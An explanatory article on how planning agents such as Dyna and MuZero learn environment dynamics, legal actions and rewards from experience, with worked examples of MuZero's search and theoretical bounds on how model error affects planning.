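# How planning agents learn the rules, the legal actions and the reward of an environment from experience

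## What a planning agent must learn when nobody gives it the rules

A planning agent is a program that chooses its actions by predicting where each one would lead and comparing the outcomes. To do this, it needs a model of its environment, which takes a situation and an action and returns what happens next. For most of the history of game-playing AI, programmers supplied the model themselves, so a chess program contained the rules of chess. This works well for chess, but not for most other tasks, because nobody can write down the rules of a kitchen or a warehouse in enough detail for a program to plan with them. The alternative is for the agent to learn the model from experience, by acting and recording what happens. Such agents belong to the field of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

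### What AlphaZero got for free

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It was given the rules as a simulator, a program that reproduces the game exactly and that the agent can query any number of times. AlphaZero chose its moves by tree search. It tried sequences of moves in the simulator, scored the resulting positions with a neural network, and averaged those scores to evaluate the first moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three things this search took from the rules: the position after each move, the legal moves in each position, and the point at which the game was over.

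If the agent isn't told what position each move leads to, it can't search ahead. It has to predict the next position from the current position and a move, using a function fitted to past games. Even small errors matter, because the search uses each prediction as the input to the next. If every prediction were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, a line of eight moves would be predicted correctly about 92% of the time, and a line of fifty about 60%.

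Without a list of legal moves, the search also spends time on illegal ones. The agent's records can't correct this, because they contain only legal moves. If the search tries moving a bishop like a knight, the learned function will still predict a resulting position, but no data constrain that prediction. If the predicted position happens to score well, the search will steer towards it.

Without the rules, a planning agent also lacks a reliable way to tell when a game has ended during its search. AlphaZero stopped searching at a finished position and used the simulator's result there instead of the network's estimate. A search without that knowledge can continue past checkmate. It also has only estimates to work with and no actual results, because the whole reward in chess comes at the end, and the simulator that detects the end also provides the result. MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero,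 replaced all three kinds of rule knowledge inside the search with a learned model.

### The vocabulary, in one maze

*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) places a learning program in a maze small enough to describe in full. The maze is a grid of six cells by nine, with some barriers, a start and a goal. The program can go up, down, left or right, and a move into a barrier or off the edge leaves it where it was. Every move brings a reward of 0 except the move into the goal, which brings +1 and sends the program back to the start. The program knows none of this beforehand.

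The program's current cell is the *state*, and the four moves are the *actions*. A *transition* is one step from a state and an action to the next state, and the *reward* is the number the program receives with it. One trip from start to goal is an *episode*, as is one game of chess, but running a chemical plant has no natural end. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "try all four directions equally often".

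The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes the whole behaviour of an environment with one function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the maze these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but in a game with dice some would be between 0 and 1. The function depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that still affects what happens next.

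What the agent tries to maximise is not the next reward but the sum of those to come, usually with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1, and the *value* of a state under a policy is the total $G$ that the agent can expect from there onward. Suppose the discount is 0.95, each trip is a separate episode, and the program always follows the shortest route. A cell next to the goal is then worth 1, the cell behind it 0.95, the one behind that 0.9025, and the start, fourteen moves out, $0.95^{13}$, or about 0.51. The discount makes shorter routes worth more. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that earns +1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and never gets any faster. It has no incentive to improve because wandering for an hour before finding the exit earns the same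 +1 as walking straight out.

A *world model* is what an agent has learned about how its environment responds to actions, in a form it can use to predict. In the maze, this is an estimate of $p$. A world model has two parts: a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state, and a *reward model*, which predicts the reward of the step. *Planning* means computing with the model, without acting, to choose an action or improve the policy. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers also apply the term to video generators. A video generator that produces convincing footage of a maze is of little use to a planner unless the footage changes correctly when the action changes.

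### Dyna: learning the model while using it

Sutton's maze program belonged to a family of designs called Dyna, from which most of the methods described below derive. After each action, a Dyna agent uses the result both to adjust its policy directly and to update its world model. Between real moves, it simulates moves in the model and learns from them by the same rule. When a real move turns out differently from the prediction, the agent revises the model, which also changes its planning.

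When the program made a hundred imaginary moves for each real one, it had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the planning version already had a policy for a large part of the maze, while a version without planning had learned only the last step before the goal.

Sutton then changed the maze partway through each experiment, which showed when a learned model stays wrong. In one experiment, a barrier closed the short route after 1,000 steps and a longer route opened. Two of the three Dyna variants found the detour after about 800 further steps, but the original design earned almost no reward after the change. In the other experiment, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old route stayed open, and only one variant ever found the shortcut. When planning, that variant added a bonus for actions it had not tried lately, proportional to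 the square root of the time since the last attempt.

The asymmetry makes sense because an agent whose model is too optimistic goes to collect the reward, fails to find it and corrects the model, while one whose model is too pessimistic never goes to look. Curiosity fixes this, but it made the curious variant earn slightly less than it might have before the shortcut appeared. These worlds were small enough to store in a table and explore completely, but the asymmetry does not depend on their size.

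### Three problems that go by the name of inferring reward

The maze program learned where the reward was. People also use "inferring the reward" to describe two other tasks, and success at one of the three is weak evidence of success at the other two.

The easiest case is predicting a reward signal that the environment emits. In a maze where every move returns a number, each move is a labelled example, so the agent can fit a reward model by ordinary supervised learning. It will discover a wrong prediction if it returns to the place where it made the mistake. Textbooks usually pose the problem in this form. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the agent knows the possible states and actions at the start, but not the dynamics or the reward function.

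Working out a win condition from a rare success signal is harder. In the puzzle games of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), for instance, nobody tells the agent the objective. If Sutton's maze had no marked goal, an agent might reach the right cell after several hundred moves and receive its +1 without knowing what earned it. The reward might depend on standing on that cell, touching the right-hand wall, or passing through a certain corner on the way. A single success fits all of these explanations, and the agent can tell them apart only in another maze, where the goal is somewhere else. A reward model that has memorised the cell predicts reward correctly in the old maze but fails in the new one. The agent needs a *goal predicate*, a test that decides for any state whether it counts as success. It also needs a decent guess at this test before its first success, which it can otherwise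 reach only by luck.

Often the environment provides no reward signal. A household robot asked to tidy a room, for example, receives no score from the room. Zhu assumes that the agent is given the task and the reward function and has to infer only the environment, but adds that designing the reward is an engineering problem in its own right, since a robot's designers may care about task success, time, energy and safety together. Exploring the room won't reveal how much each should count, because that is not a fact about the room. The evidence has to come from people, through instructions, demonstrations or corrections.

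A wrong answer to this last problem can also go unnoticed. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Such a program's reward model could predict every reward correctly, and nothing in its data would show that its designers wanted it to win.

### Illegal, ineffective and bad actions

The word "legal" is similarly ambiguous. An environment can reject an action, as a chess server does when a player tries to move a rook diagonally, and wait for another. It can accept an action that has no effect, like a step into a barrier in Sutton's maze, which uses up a turn and leaves the program in place. Or the action can work as intended but be a bad choice, like a step away from the goal.

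A step in the wrong direction is worse than an action that has no effect. With a discount factor of 0.95, bumping into a barrier reduces the value the program can get from its cell by 5%, because it delays all later rewards by one step. A step in the wrong direction reduces that value by nearly 10%, because the program also has to walk back.

Researchers differ on which actions count as invalid. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use walking into a wall as their example of an invalid action, though Sutton's maze allows it. In Sutton and Barto's five-by-five grid, a step off the edge leaves the agent in place and gives a reward of −1. The same chapter describes a can-collecting robot that cannot choose to recharge when its battery is high, on the ground that this would always be foolish. This turns the designer's opinion that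 an action is bad into a rule about which actions are available. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, count an action as valid only if its preconditions hold and its result is not catastrophic, so they also treat walking into lava as invalid.

What an agent can learn about illegal actions depends on what "illegal" means. If the environment rejects an action outright, the rejection gives the agent a clear training label. If an action has no effect, the agent doesn't need a concept of legality, because a dynamics model that predicts "same cell" is correct, although a button press with no visible result may have started a hidden timer. If an action is merely bad, the value estimates account for it. Many systems avoid the question with an *action mask*, a list supplied from outside that rules out illegal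 actions before the agent chooses. An agent with a mask never tries an illegal action, so it has no opportunity to learn what makes one illegal.

Huang and Ontañón measured how much masking invalid actions helps an agent. Their agent gathered resources in a simple strategy game where, on the largest map, a random choice of which unit to command was valid about once in 290 tries. With a mask covering the choice of units and targets, the agent scored 40 on all four map sizes. With penalties for invalid actions instead, it reached 40 only on the smallest map, at one of the four penalty settings, and scored 1 or less on each of the other maps. When they removed the mask from agents that had trained with it, the score on the largest map fell to about 17.

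Zabounidis and colleagues offer an explanation for why agents without a mask do so badly. In a corridor with a staircase at the far end, for example, "descend" is useless in every cell of the corridor, so training pushes its probability down there. Because the same network parameters serve every cell, the probability also falls at the staircase before the agent has reached it. They prove that if the network represents the corridor and the staircase in similar enough ways, the probability of descending at the staircase is at most $e^{-K}/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ is the sum of all the pushes so far. The agent therefore rarely tries to descend when it gets there. Their remedy is to also train the network to predict which actions are valid. Their agent scored 43.2 with these predictions and 43.9 with the true mask. So an agent can learn which actions are legal, at least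 when the true mask is available during training to supply the labels.

Neither study involves lookahead, so the figures do not apply directly to planning agents. The trap plausibly affects them too, because many planners use a *policy prior*, a network's first guess at which actions are good, to decide what to try in the search. They will seldom test an action that has almost no probability under that guess.

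### What kinds of evidence there are

The strongest results on learned models come from games, which have fixed rules and a clear score. Determining how far these results apply to environments with neither is hard and requires more than one kind of evidence.

Proofs can show what an agent could ever determine from data, such as whether it could tell two reward functions apart by observing only behaviour. They can also show how much model error a planner can tolerate. These results depend on assumptions that real environments may not meet. In familiar games the true rules are known, so researchers can compare the learned model with the simulator, as Schrittwieser and colleagues did for Go. Games that hide their rules and goals test whether an agent can discover them in a reasonable number of moves, although a designer still wrote a win condition and the game reports when the player has met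 it. Open worlds let a player pursue any number of projects and have no final victory, so an agent's score depends on what the researchers chose to count.

Robots, web agents and deployed systems are the closest examples of agents that must learn without being given the rules, because, as Zhu points out, they may have no accurate simulator and no easy way to start again after a mistake. The same conditions rarely allow a clean comparison, because when a robot fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model, the planner or the reward was at fault. Cases where an agent learned the wrong goal show that this can happen and how, but not how often.

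## How MuZero learns a model and plans with it

MuZero uses AlphaZero's tree search without a simulator. To predict the result of a move, the search uses a neural network trained on games MuZero has already played. The same algorithm plays Go, chess and shogi as well as 57 Atari video games, where the input is the screen and the actions are joystick movements and button presses.

### Three functions and a hidden state

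Schrittwieser and colleagues build the model from three functions, all of them neural networks that they train together:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the networks, and the superscript counts imagined steps ahead, with 0 for the present. The *representation function* $h$ turns the observations so far into a *hidden state*, which is an array of numbers. The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, so it serves as both the dynamics model and the reward model. The *prediction function* $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. MuZero calls $h$ once per real move, on the real board or screen. It then plans entirely in hidden states, without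 producing a picture of any future board.

In Go, the hidden state is far bigger than the board, with 256 numbers for each of the 361 points, or 92,416 in all. The design doesn't tie any of these numbers to a particular stone. David Silver, who led the team, told Fortune (2020) that they were telling the system to "make up your own internal fiction about how the world works", and were content as long as the fiction matched reality when the system used it. Researchers call a model like this value-equivalent, because it only has to predict rewards and values correctly.

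The dynamics function is deterministic, so each hidden state and action lead to exactly one next hidden state. This suits board games, where the opponent's replies are further actions in the tree, but not games with dice.

### Training on five steps at a time

MuZero starts with random networks and has to generate its own data. At every real move it runs a search, picks an action, and stores the observation, the action, the reward that followed and the results of the search. A separate process then samples a position from these records and replays the next $K = 5$ moves through the model. It runs $h$ on the observations up to that position and applies $g$ five times, feeding in the actions that MuZero really took. At each of the six resulting hidden states, $f$ predicts a policy and a value. Training adjusts all three functions at once to reduce the total error:

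$$L(\theta) = c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left( E^{\text{reward}}_k + E^{\text{value}}_k + E^{\text{policy}}_k \right)$$

The three errors measure how far the reward, value and policy predicted at imagined step $k$ are from their targets $u$, $z$ and $\pi$, which come from the matching real step. The first term discourages large parameters. *Pseudocode for MuZero Unplugged*, by the GitHub user ipsec, reproduces code for a later version of the algorithm, in which the reward error starts at $k = 1$ because no action leads into the first hidden state.

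The reward target $u$ is simply the reward that the environment gave. The policy target $\pi$ is the share of simulations that the search spent on each action, so a move that took up 400 of 800 simulations gets a target of 0.5. The value target $z$ is more complicated, because an Atari game can last half an hour and waiting for the end would make learning slow and noisy. MuZero adds up the next $n$ real rewards and uses the search's own estimate $\nu$ for everything after that:

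$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

In Atari, $n$ is 10 and the discount is 0.997. Suppose MuZero scores one point on the third of the ten steps and nothing on the others, and the search at the tenth step estimates the rest of the game at 4 points. The target is then $0.997^2 + 0.997^{10} \times 4$, or about 4.88, most of which comes from the search's estimate rather than observed reward. In board games, the target is the final result of the game (−1, 0 or +1).

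This loss has no term for predicting the next board. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the dynamics function learns only from errors in predicted reward, value and policy. For board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues drop the reward error too. Anything MuZero learns about the rules of Go therefore comes from who won and which moves its searches favored.

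The error in MuZero's predicted policy carries a lot of information about the rules. When a move in Go captures stones, the points under them become free, and the search in the next position may spend many simulations on playing there. If the hidden state from the dynamics function doesn't reflect the capture, the policy predicted from it will be wrong, and training will correct it. The model learns the capture rule because it needs the rule to predict what the search will do next, so it would not learn a rule that never affected play.

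This training is somewhat circular, because the search that supplies the policy target runs on the same networks that the target is meant to improve. A reader raised this point under *MuZero Intuition* (Schrittwieser, 2020), a blog post by the lead author. Schrittwieser agreed, but answered that a search combines many value estimates and so gives a better policy than the network's first guess, which makes it worth imitating. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) calls this arrangement expert iteration. Real rewards and real results keep coming in through $u$ and $z$, which stops the loop from drifting away from reality.

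### One search, step by step

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation has three stages and follows one path down a tree of imagined moves, starting from the root, which represents the real position.

**Selection.** From the root, the simulation repeatedly picks the action with the highest score until it reaches a move that the search hasn't tried yet:

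$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + C\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(a)}, \qquad C = c_1 + \ln\left(1 + \frac{n+1}{c_2}\right)$$

$Q$ is the average return that earlier simulations found after this action, $P$ is the policy prior, $N$ is the number of times the search has taken the action, and $n$ is the sum of these counts over all actions at the node. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$. The factor $C$ grows only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

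Suppose a position has two moves. The search has tried the first 15 times, with an average of 0.6 and a prior of 0.8. It has tried the second only once, with an average of 0.4 and a prior of 0.2. The first move scores $0.6 + 0.8 \times 4/16 \times 1.25 = 0.85$ and the second scores $0.4 + 0.2 \times 4/2 \times 1.25 = 0.90$. The search therefore takes the second move. Its average is lower, but a single try is weak evidence of its value. As the visits add up, the bonus shrinks and the search chooses by the averages.

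**Expansion.** At the untried move, MuZero calls the dynamics function once to get a reward and a new hidden state, and the prediction function once to get a policy prior and a value. It stores all four in the tree. Later simulations that pass through the node look them up, so a search requires computation of the same order as AlphaZero's.

**Backup.** The new information then travels back up to the root. Suppose that the simulation took two imagined steps with predicted rewards of 0 and 1, that the value at the new leaf is 0.5, and that the discount is 0.9. The return for the first action is

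$$G = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.9^2 \times 0.5 = 0 + 0.9 + 0.405 = 1.305$$

and for the second action it is $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.45$. MuZero adds each return to the running average for its action. If the search had already tried the first action four times with an average of 1.0, the new average is $(4 \times 1.0 + 1.305)/5 = 1.061$.

The indices matter to anyone implementing this from the paper, because the printed update, read literally, credits an action with the return that begins one step after it, omitting the action's own reward. The code that ipsec reproduces stores that later return at the node and adds the action's own reward when it compares actions, which gives the 1.305 above. In two-player games, the code also flips the sign of the value whenever the other player is to move.

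MuZero can't use an average of 1.061 directly in the selection formula, because the bonus is designed for values between 0 and 1. AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because chess has a known best and worst result. Atari scores vary widely, from a maximum of 21 in Pong to over a million in Atlantis. MuZero rescales each average using the smallest and largest values it has found so far in the current tree. If those are 0.2 and 1.5, then 1.061 becomes $(1.061 - 0.2)/(1.5 - 0.2)$, or about 0.66. The designers therefore don't have to specify what a good score is in each game.

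After the last simulation, MuZero picks a real action using the visit counts at the root. Early in Atari training, it picks each action with probability proportional to its visit count, so if one action has 40 visits and another has 10, it picks the more visited action 80% of the time. Late in training, it first raises the counts to the fourth power, which increases that probability to 99.6%.

### Legal moves: a mask at the root and none below it

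Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero gets the list of legal moves only at the root of the search tree, which is a real position where it can query the environment. It can't do this deeper in the tree, so every node below the root has a branch for every action in the game, legal or not.

Schrittwieser and colleagues justify this in one sentence of an appendix, which says that the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training data. In noughts and crosses, for example, suppose that Cross has taken the centre square and Nought is to move. The environment lists eight legal moves, and MuZero builds branches only for those eight. However many simulations it runs, none starts with the centre square, so the policy target for that square is exactly zero. The same is true of every occupied square in every stored position, so the network trains on thousands of occupied squares whose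 target is zero.

Suppose MuZero is playing Cross on an empty board and its search simulates taking the centre. The next node has nine branches, one of which puts a nought on top of the cross. The prior for that branch should be tiny, because MuZero has been trained on this exact step. Starting from an empty board, it applied the dynamics function with "square 5" and was trained to predict the policy of a search in which square 5 was masked. That prediction requires the dynamics function to record in the hidden state that the square is taken.

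The prior for an illegal move will never be exactly zero, but it doesn't have to be. If the prior is 0.0001, the move's bonus after 100 visits to the node is about $0.0001 \times 10 \times 1.25$. In the published code an untried move has a value score of 0, so its total score is just this bonus, roughly 0.001. The search will try the illegal move only if every legal move scores less than that, which is rare.

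This falls short of learning the rules, because a legal move that the search never visits also gets a target of zero. The policy prior therefore doesn't separate illegal moves from bad ones, and nobody could work out the rules of noughts and crosses from it. At the root, MuZero mixes random noise into the prior for legal moves only, with a weight of 25% in the published code, so that moves with a low prior still get a chance. This gives some protection against the trap that Zabounidis and colleagues described, where training suppresses an action before the agent reaches the place where it is useful. The protection depends on the legal-move mask, because without one much of the noise would go to illegal moves.

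The prior of an illegal move is also not guaranteed to stay low everywhere in the tree. Training covers hidden states at most five steps from a real position, along moves that MuZero played, but a search goes deeper. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports an average depth of about 15 for a 400-simulation tree in 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. The search also considers moves that no sensible player would make, and the resulting positions may resemble nothing in the training records. In such states the network is extrapolating, and it may well give an occupied square a fairly high prior.

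If the search follows an illegal move, the dynamics function still returns a hidden state, and the search continues from it. No training data constrain that state, so all the values below it in the search tree are guesses about a position that can't exist.

Guei and colleagues found moves like this in practice. They trained MuZero on Gomoku with an added decoder network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board. One branch of the search tree they drew placed a stone on an occupied point. The decoder produced sharp boards for valid positions and blurry ones for invalid positions, which suggests that the invalid positions were unlike those the model had seen in training.

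The mask at the root prevents MuZero from playing an illegal move, but it can still misjudge the legal ones. Suppose that Nought has just blocked Cross's row by taking square 3. If the search then lets Cross play on square 3 anyway, and the network treats the row as complete, a good block will look like a losing move. Averaging in the tree reduces this error, since one bad branch is only a small part of the total, but doesn't remove it.

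The arrangement therefore depends on the policy prior keeping the search close to situations familiar from training. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude that, more generally, the prior steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the objection that a planner that ignored the prior would lose this protection. A breadth-first search, for example, tries every action at each level before going deeper, so a low prior doesn't keep it away from illegal moves. The agent in that paper learns to predict the legal actions directly and leaves the others out of the tree, which works with many kinds of planner.

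MuZero can also work without the mask. In a comment under *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser wrote that if the environment permits illegal moves, MuZero will learn that they lead to a low value and avoid them. This must depend on how the environment responds. If an illegal move loses the game or wastes a turn, its value is low and MuZero can learn this. If the environment merely rejects the move and waits for another, as a chess server does, the position doesn't change. With a discount of 1, which MuZero uses in board games, the rejected move is then worth as much as the best legal one, so the designer would have to add a penalty.

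In Atari, all 18 actions are always legal, though some do nothing. Schrittwieser and colleagues give the network the last 32 actions as well as the last 32 screen images, because an action in Atari doesn't always have a visible effect.

### Searching past the end of the game

The search tree doesn't mark the end of the game either, so MuZero can keep exploring moves after checkmate. To make this harmless, Schrittwieser and colleagues treat finished positions as *absorbing states* during training. An absorbing state is one that the agent can't leave and in which it receives no further reward.

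The code that ipsec reproduces gives every position past the end of a game a value target of 0 and an empty policy target. Suppose the last move of a game with rewards along the way earns a reward of 1. If the search stops there, the return for that move is 1. If the search continues for three more steps and the model has learned correctly, those steps add rewards of 0 and a final value of 0, so the return is still 1. Board games need a different convention because MuZero predicts no rewards there, and the value alone has to represent the result. The network should then keep predicting the same result however many moves the search adds.

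Training replays only five steps at a time, so it can include at most a few steps past the end of a game. Guei and colleagues tested in Gomoku whether the model's predictions hold up beyond the end. In the search tree they drew, Black had already won, but the search continued until White also had five in a row. The predicted value barely changed and still favoured Black. They then ran the model for up to 100 steps past the end of each of 500 recent training games, and the predicted values stayed accurate for about 10 steps.

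Ten steps is a useful margin, but large searches near the end of a game will exceed it. Guei and colleagues found that the share of these impossible positions in the tree grew during the last five moves of a game, and also grew with the size of the search, up to the 1,600 simulations they tried. When few real moves remain, the search can only go deeper by adding impossible positions.

MuZero's model contains no explicit test for whether a game is over. Ideally, its value estimate stops changing once a simulated game has ended. The environment reports when the real game ends, so MuZero doesn't need to detect a win itself.

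### What MuZero is still given

Google DeepMind (2020) announced that MuZero masters its games without anyone having to tell it the rules. For the inside of the search, this is accurate. Outside the search, MuZero still receives four things from its designers or its environment:

- **The action set.** MuZero chooses from a fixed list of actions that somebody wrote down in advance. For chess, the designers described each move by its starting square, its target square and any promotion. The list includes moves that are never legal, but MuZero doesn't have to discover that chess consists of moving one piece from one square to another.
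- **The legal actions in the current position.** The environment supplies these before every real move, and MuZero uses them to mask the root.
- **A reward after every real step.** In Atari this is the change in score. In board games it is 0 until the last move, and then −1, 0 or +1.
- **The boundaries of each episode.** The environment reports when a game is over, and training uses this to label the positions past the end.

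The published code also gives the search the player to move, at imagined nodes as well as real ones. Some knowledge of the rules enters through the choice of input. For Go and shogi, the network receives the last 8 board positions. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues raised this to 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. That choice relied on knowing that chess allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which makes 100 positions.

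MuZero's training also relied on environments that could be restarted after every loss, without limit. The main Atari version used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. MuZero doesn't need a simulator to plan, but it practised in one in these experiments. A household robot has a list of motor commands, the first item above, but would need another source for everything else.

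### Variants and successors

Most later variants remove one restriction of the original. *MuZero Reanalyze*, which appeared in the same paper, learns more from each game by running new searches on old positions with the latest network, and it takes 80% of its policy targets from these searches. *MuZero Unplugged* extends this method so that it can learn entirely from stored games. *Sampled MuZero* searches over a small random sample of actions at each node, so it can handle tasks with too many actions to list, such as controlling robot joints. *Stochastic MuZero* splits each step into the agent's action and a chance event, and the search tree branches on both. *Gumbel MuZero* changes how the search picks actions, and according to He and colleagues it performs strongly in Go with as few as two or four simulations per move.

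*EfficientZero* is the best-known variant of MuZero for small amounts of data. It adds a term to MuZero's original loss that pushes each predicted hidden state towards the one that the representation function computes from the real next observation. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that EfficientZero averaged 194.3% of human performance on a set of Atari games after two hours of play.

In 2026 MuZero was still the standard example of tree search in a learned model, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses it to introduce the approach. Most recent work has aimed to extend it to more tasks or make it faster. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) presents ScaleZero, which also searches in hidden states but trains a single model on many tasks. The paper tests it on Atari games, simulated physical control and text adventures. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer, the type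 of network behind large language models, to expand many nodes of the tree in parallel, whereas MuZero expands them one at a time.

Outside board games and Atari, many systems now use other designs. TD-MPC2, which the *World Models* survey also covers, learns a hidden-state model much as MuZero does but plans without a search tree. It generates whole sequences of continuous actions, scores each one with the model, and uses a value function to estimate the return after the sequence ends. The Dreamer agents plan even less when choosing an action and instead train their policies on experience simulated by their learned models.

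*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a more radical change from DeepMind, a system called DiscoRL in which a neural network replaces the hand-designed learning rule. MuZero's designers chose to have the agent predict rewards, values and policies, and wrote the loss that trains it to do so. In DiscoRL, a second network computes the loss, and the agent makes extra predictions whose meaning nobody has fixed in advance. The researchers improved the second network based on how well a large population of agents learned with it. The resulting rule beat or roughly matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks without using a tree search. DiscoRL still learns from rewards that the environment supplies.

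Some researchers still prefer an exact simulator when one is available. *Finding the Time to Think* studies games that keep running while the agent plans. Its agent commits to its next few actions, computes the exact state they will lead to, and plans from that state. This prediction must always be correct, so the method needs a perfect simulator like AlphaZero's rather than a learned model like MuZero's.

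## Theory: how accurate a model must be for planning

MuZero trains its model on the games it has played, but its search also uses the model to judge moves it hasn't played. Some mathematical results address how wrong such judgements can be. The oldest concerns predicting how well one fixed policy will do, which is an easier task than planning.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose somebody computes the value of one policy twice, once in the real environment and once in a learned model. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far apart the two answers can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it with exact constants. The environment and the model have the same states, actions and discount $\gamma$, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound depends on two numbers:

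- $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the predicted reward of a step, over all states (the sup norm).
- $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error in the predicted next state, in the $L_1$ norm. For one state, this is the sum over all possible next states of the absolute difference between the real and the predicted probability.

Both limits must hold in every state and for every policy. Then, for every state $s$ and policy $\pi$,

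$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V$ is the value in the environment and $\hat V$ the value in the model.

The reward term is the discounted sum of the model's reward errors at each step. With an error of 0.01 per step and a discount of 0.99, it equals $0.01/(1 - 0.99) = 1$. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the largest possible value at this discount is 100, so the reward errors could put the model's value estimate off by 1% of that maximum.

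Errors in the dynamics matter far more, because one wrong transition puts the agent in the wrong state and so affects all the rewards that follow. If $\epsilon_T$ is 0.01, the model misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step, and the second term is already 49.5. If $\epsilon_T$ is 0.1, the term is 495, which is uninformative on a scale that ends at 100.

Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof overcounts. It charges the model for newly misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They tracked the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead, which after $t$ steps is still at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. This gives

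$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{2(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\epsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)\,\bigl(2(1-\gamma) + \gamma\,\epsilon_T\bigr)}$$

With perfect rewards, the bound is now about 33 for $\epsilon_T = 0.01$ and 83 for $\epsilon_T = 0.1$. No general bound can be smaller, because a two-state example reaches it. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, so the state's value is 100. In the model, the agent has a 0.5% chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward, which lowers the first state's value to about 67.

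The lemma is hard to apply to a trained network because $\epsilon_T$ must bound the model's error in every state. A training loss averages over the states in the agent's records, so it can be low even when the error is large in a state the agent has never visited.

### Why planning is harder than evaluation

A planner chooses the policy with the highest estimated value, so it can lose value when its model underestimates the best policy and overestimates a worse one. Suppose the best policy is worth 60 and the model's estimate is 59, while another policy is worth 58.1 and the model's estimate is 59.1. Each estimate is off by 1, but the planner chooses the second policy and loses 1.9. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from planning in a wrong model is at most twice the evaluation error. At a discount of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can therefore produce an evaluation error of up to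 1 and a loss of up to 2.

Unbiased errors can also do harm. If 100 plans are all worth exactly 50 and the model's estimates scatter around 50, the plan with the highest estimate is the one the model overestimates most. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, put the overestimate at about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ for $N$ candidates of similar real quality, where the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. That is about $3\sigma$ for 100 candidates and $4.3\sigma$ for 10,000. Among such candidates, a larger search therefore raises the chosen plan's estimated value without improving the plan.

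A model's average accuracy does little to protect a planner from choosing a bad plan. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, bounds the loss from choosing a plan other than the best one by the model's errors on just those two plans. The planner tends to choose a plan whose value the model overestimates, and such plans are typically ones that the training data don't cover.

These formulas assume a fixed list of candidates, whereas real planners adapt their candidates as they search. Jia and colleagues therefore tested the formulas' prediction on planners that look for actions whose predicted outcome resembles a picture of the goal. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the planner's score ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time when applied to the real outcomes, but only 54% of the time when applied to the model's predictions, where chance is 50%. Averaging stored demonstrations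 without using the model solved 127 of 168 tasks, while using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87. On two other sets of tasks, where the model was accurate enough, most failures occurred because the planner never tried a good action that would have scored higher than the one it chose.

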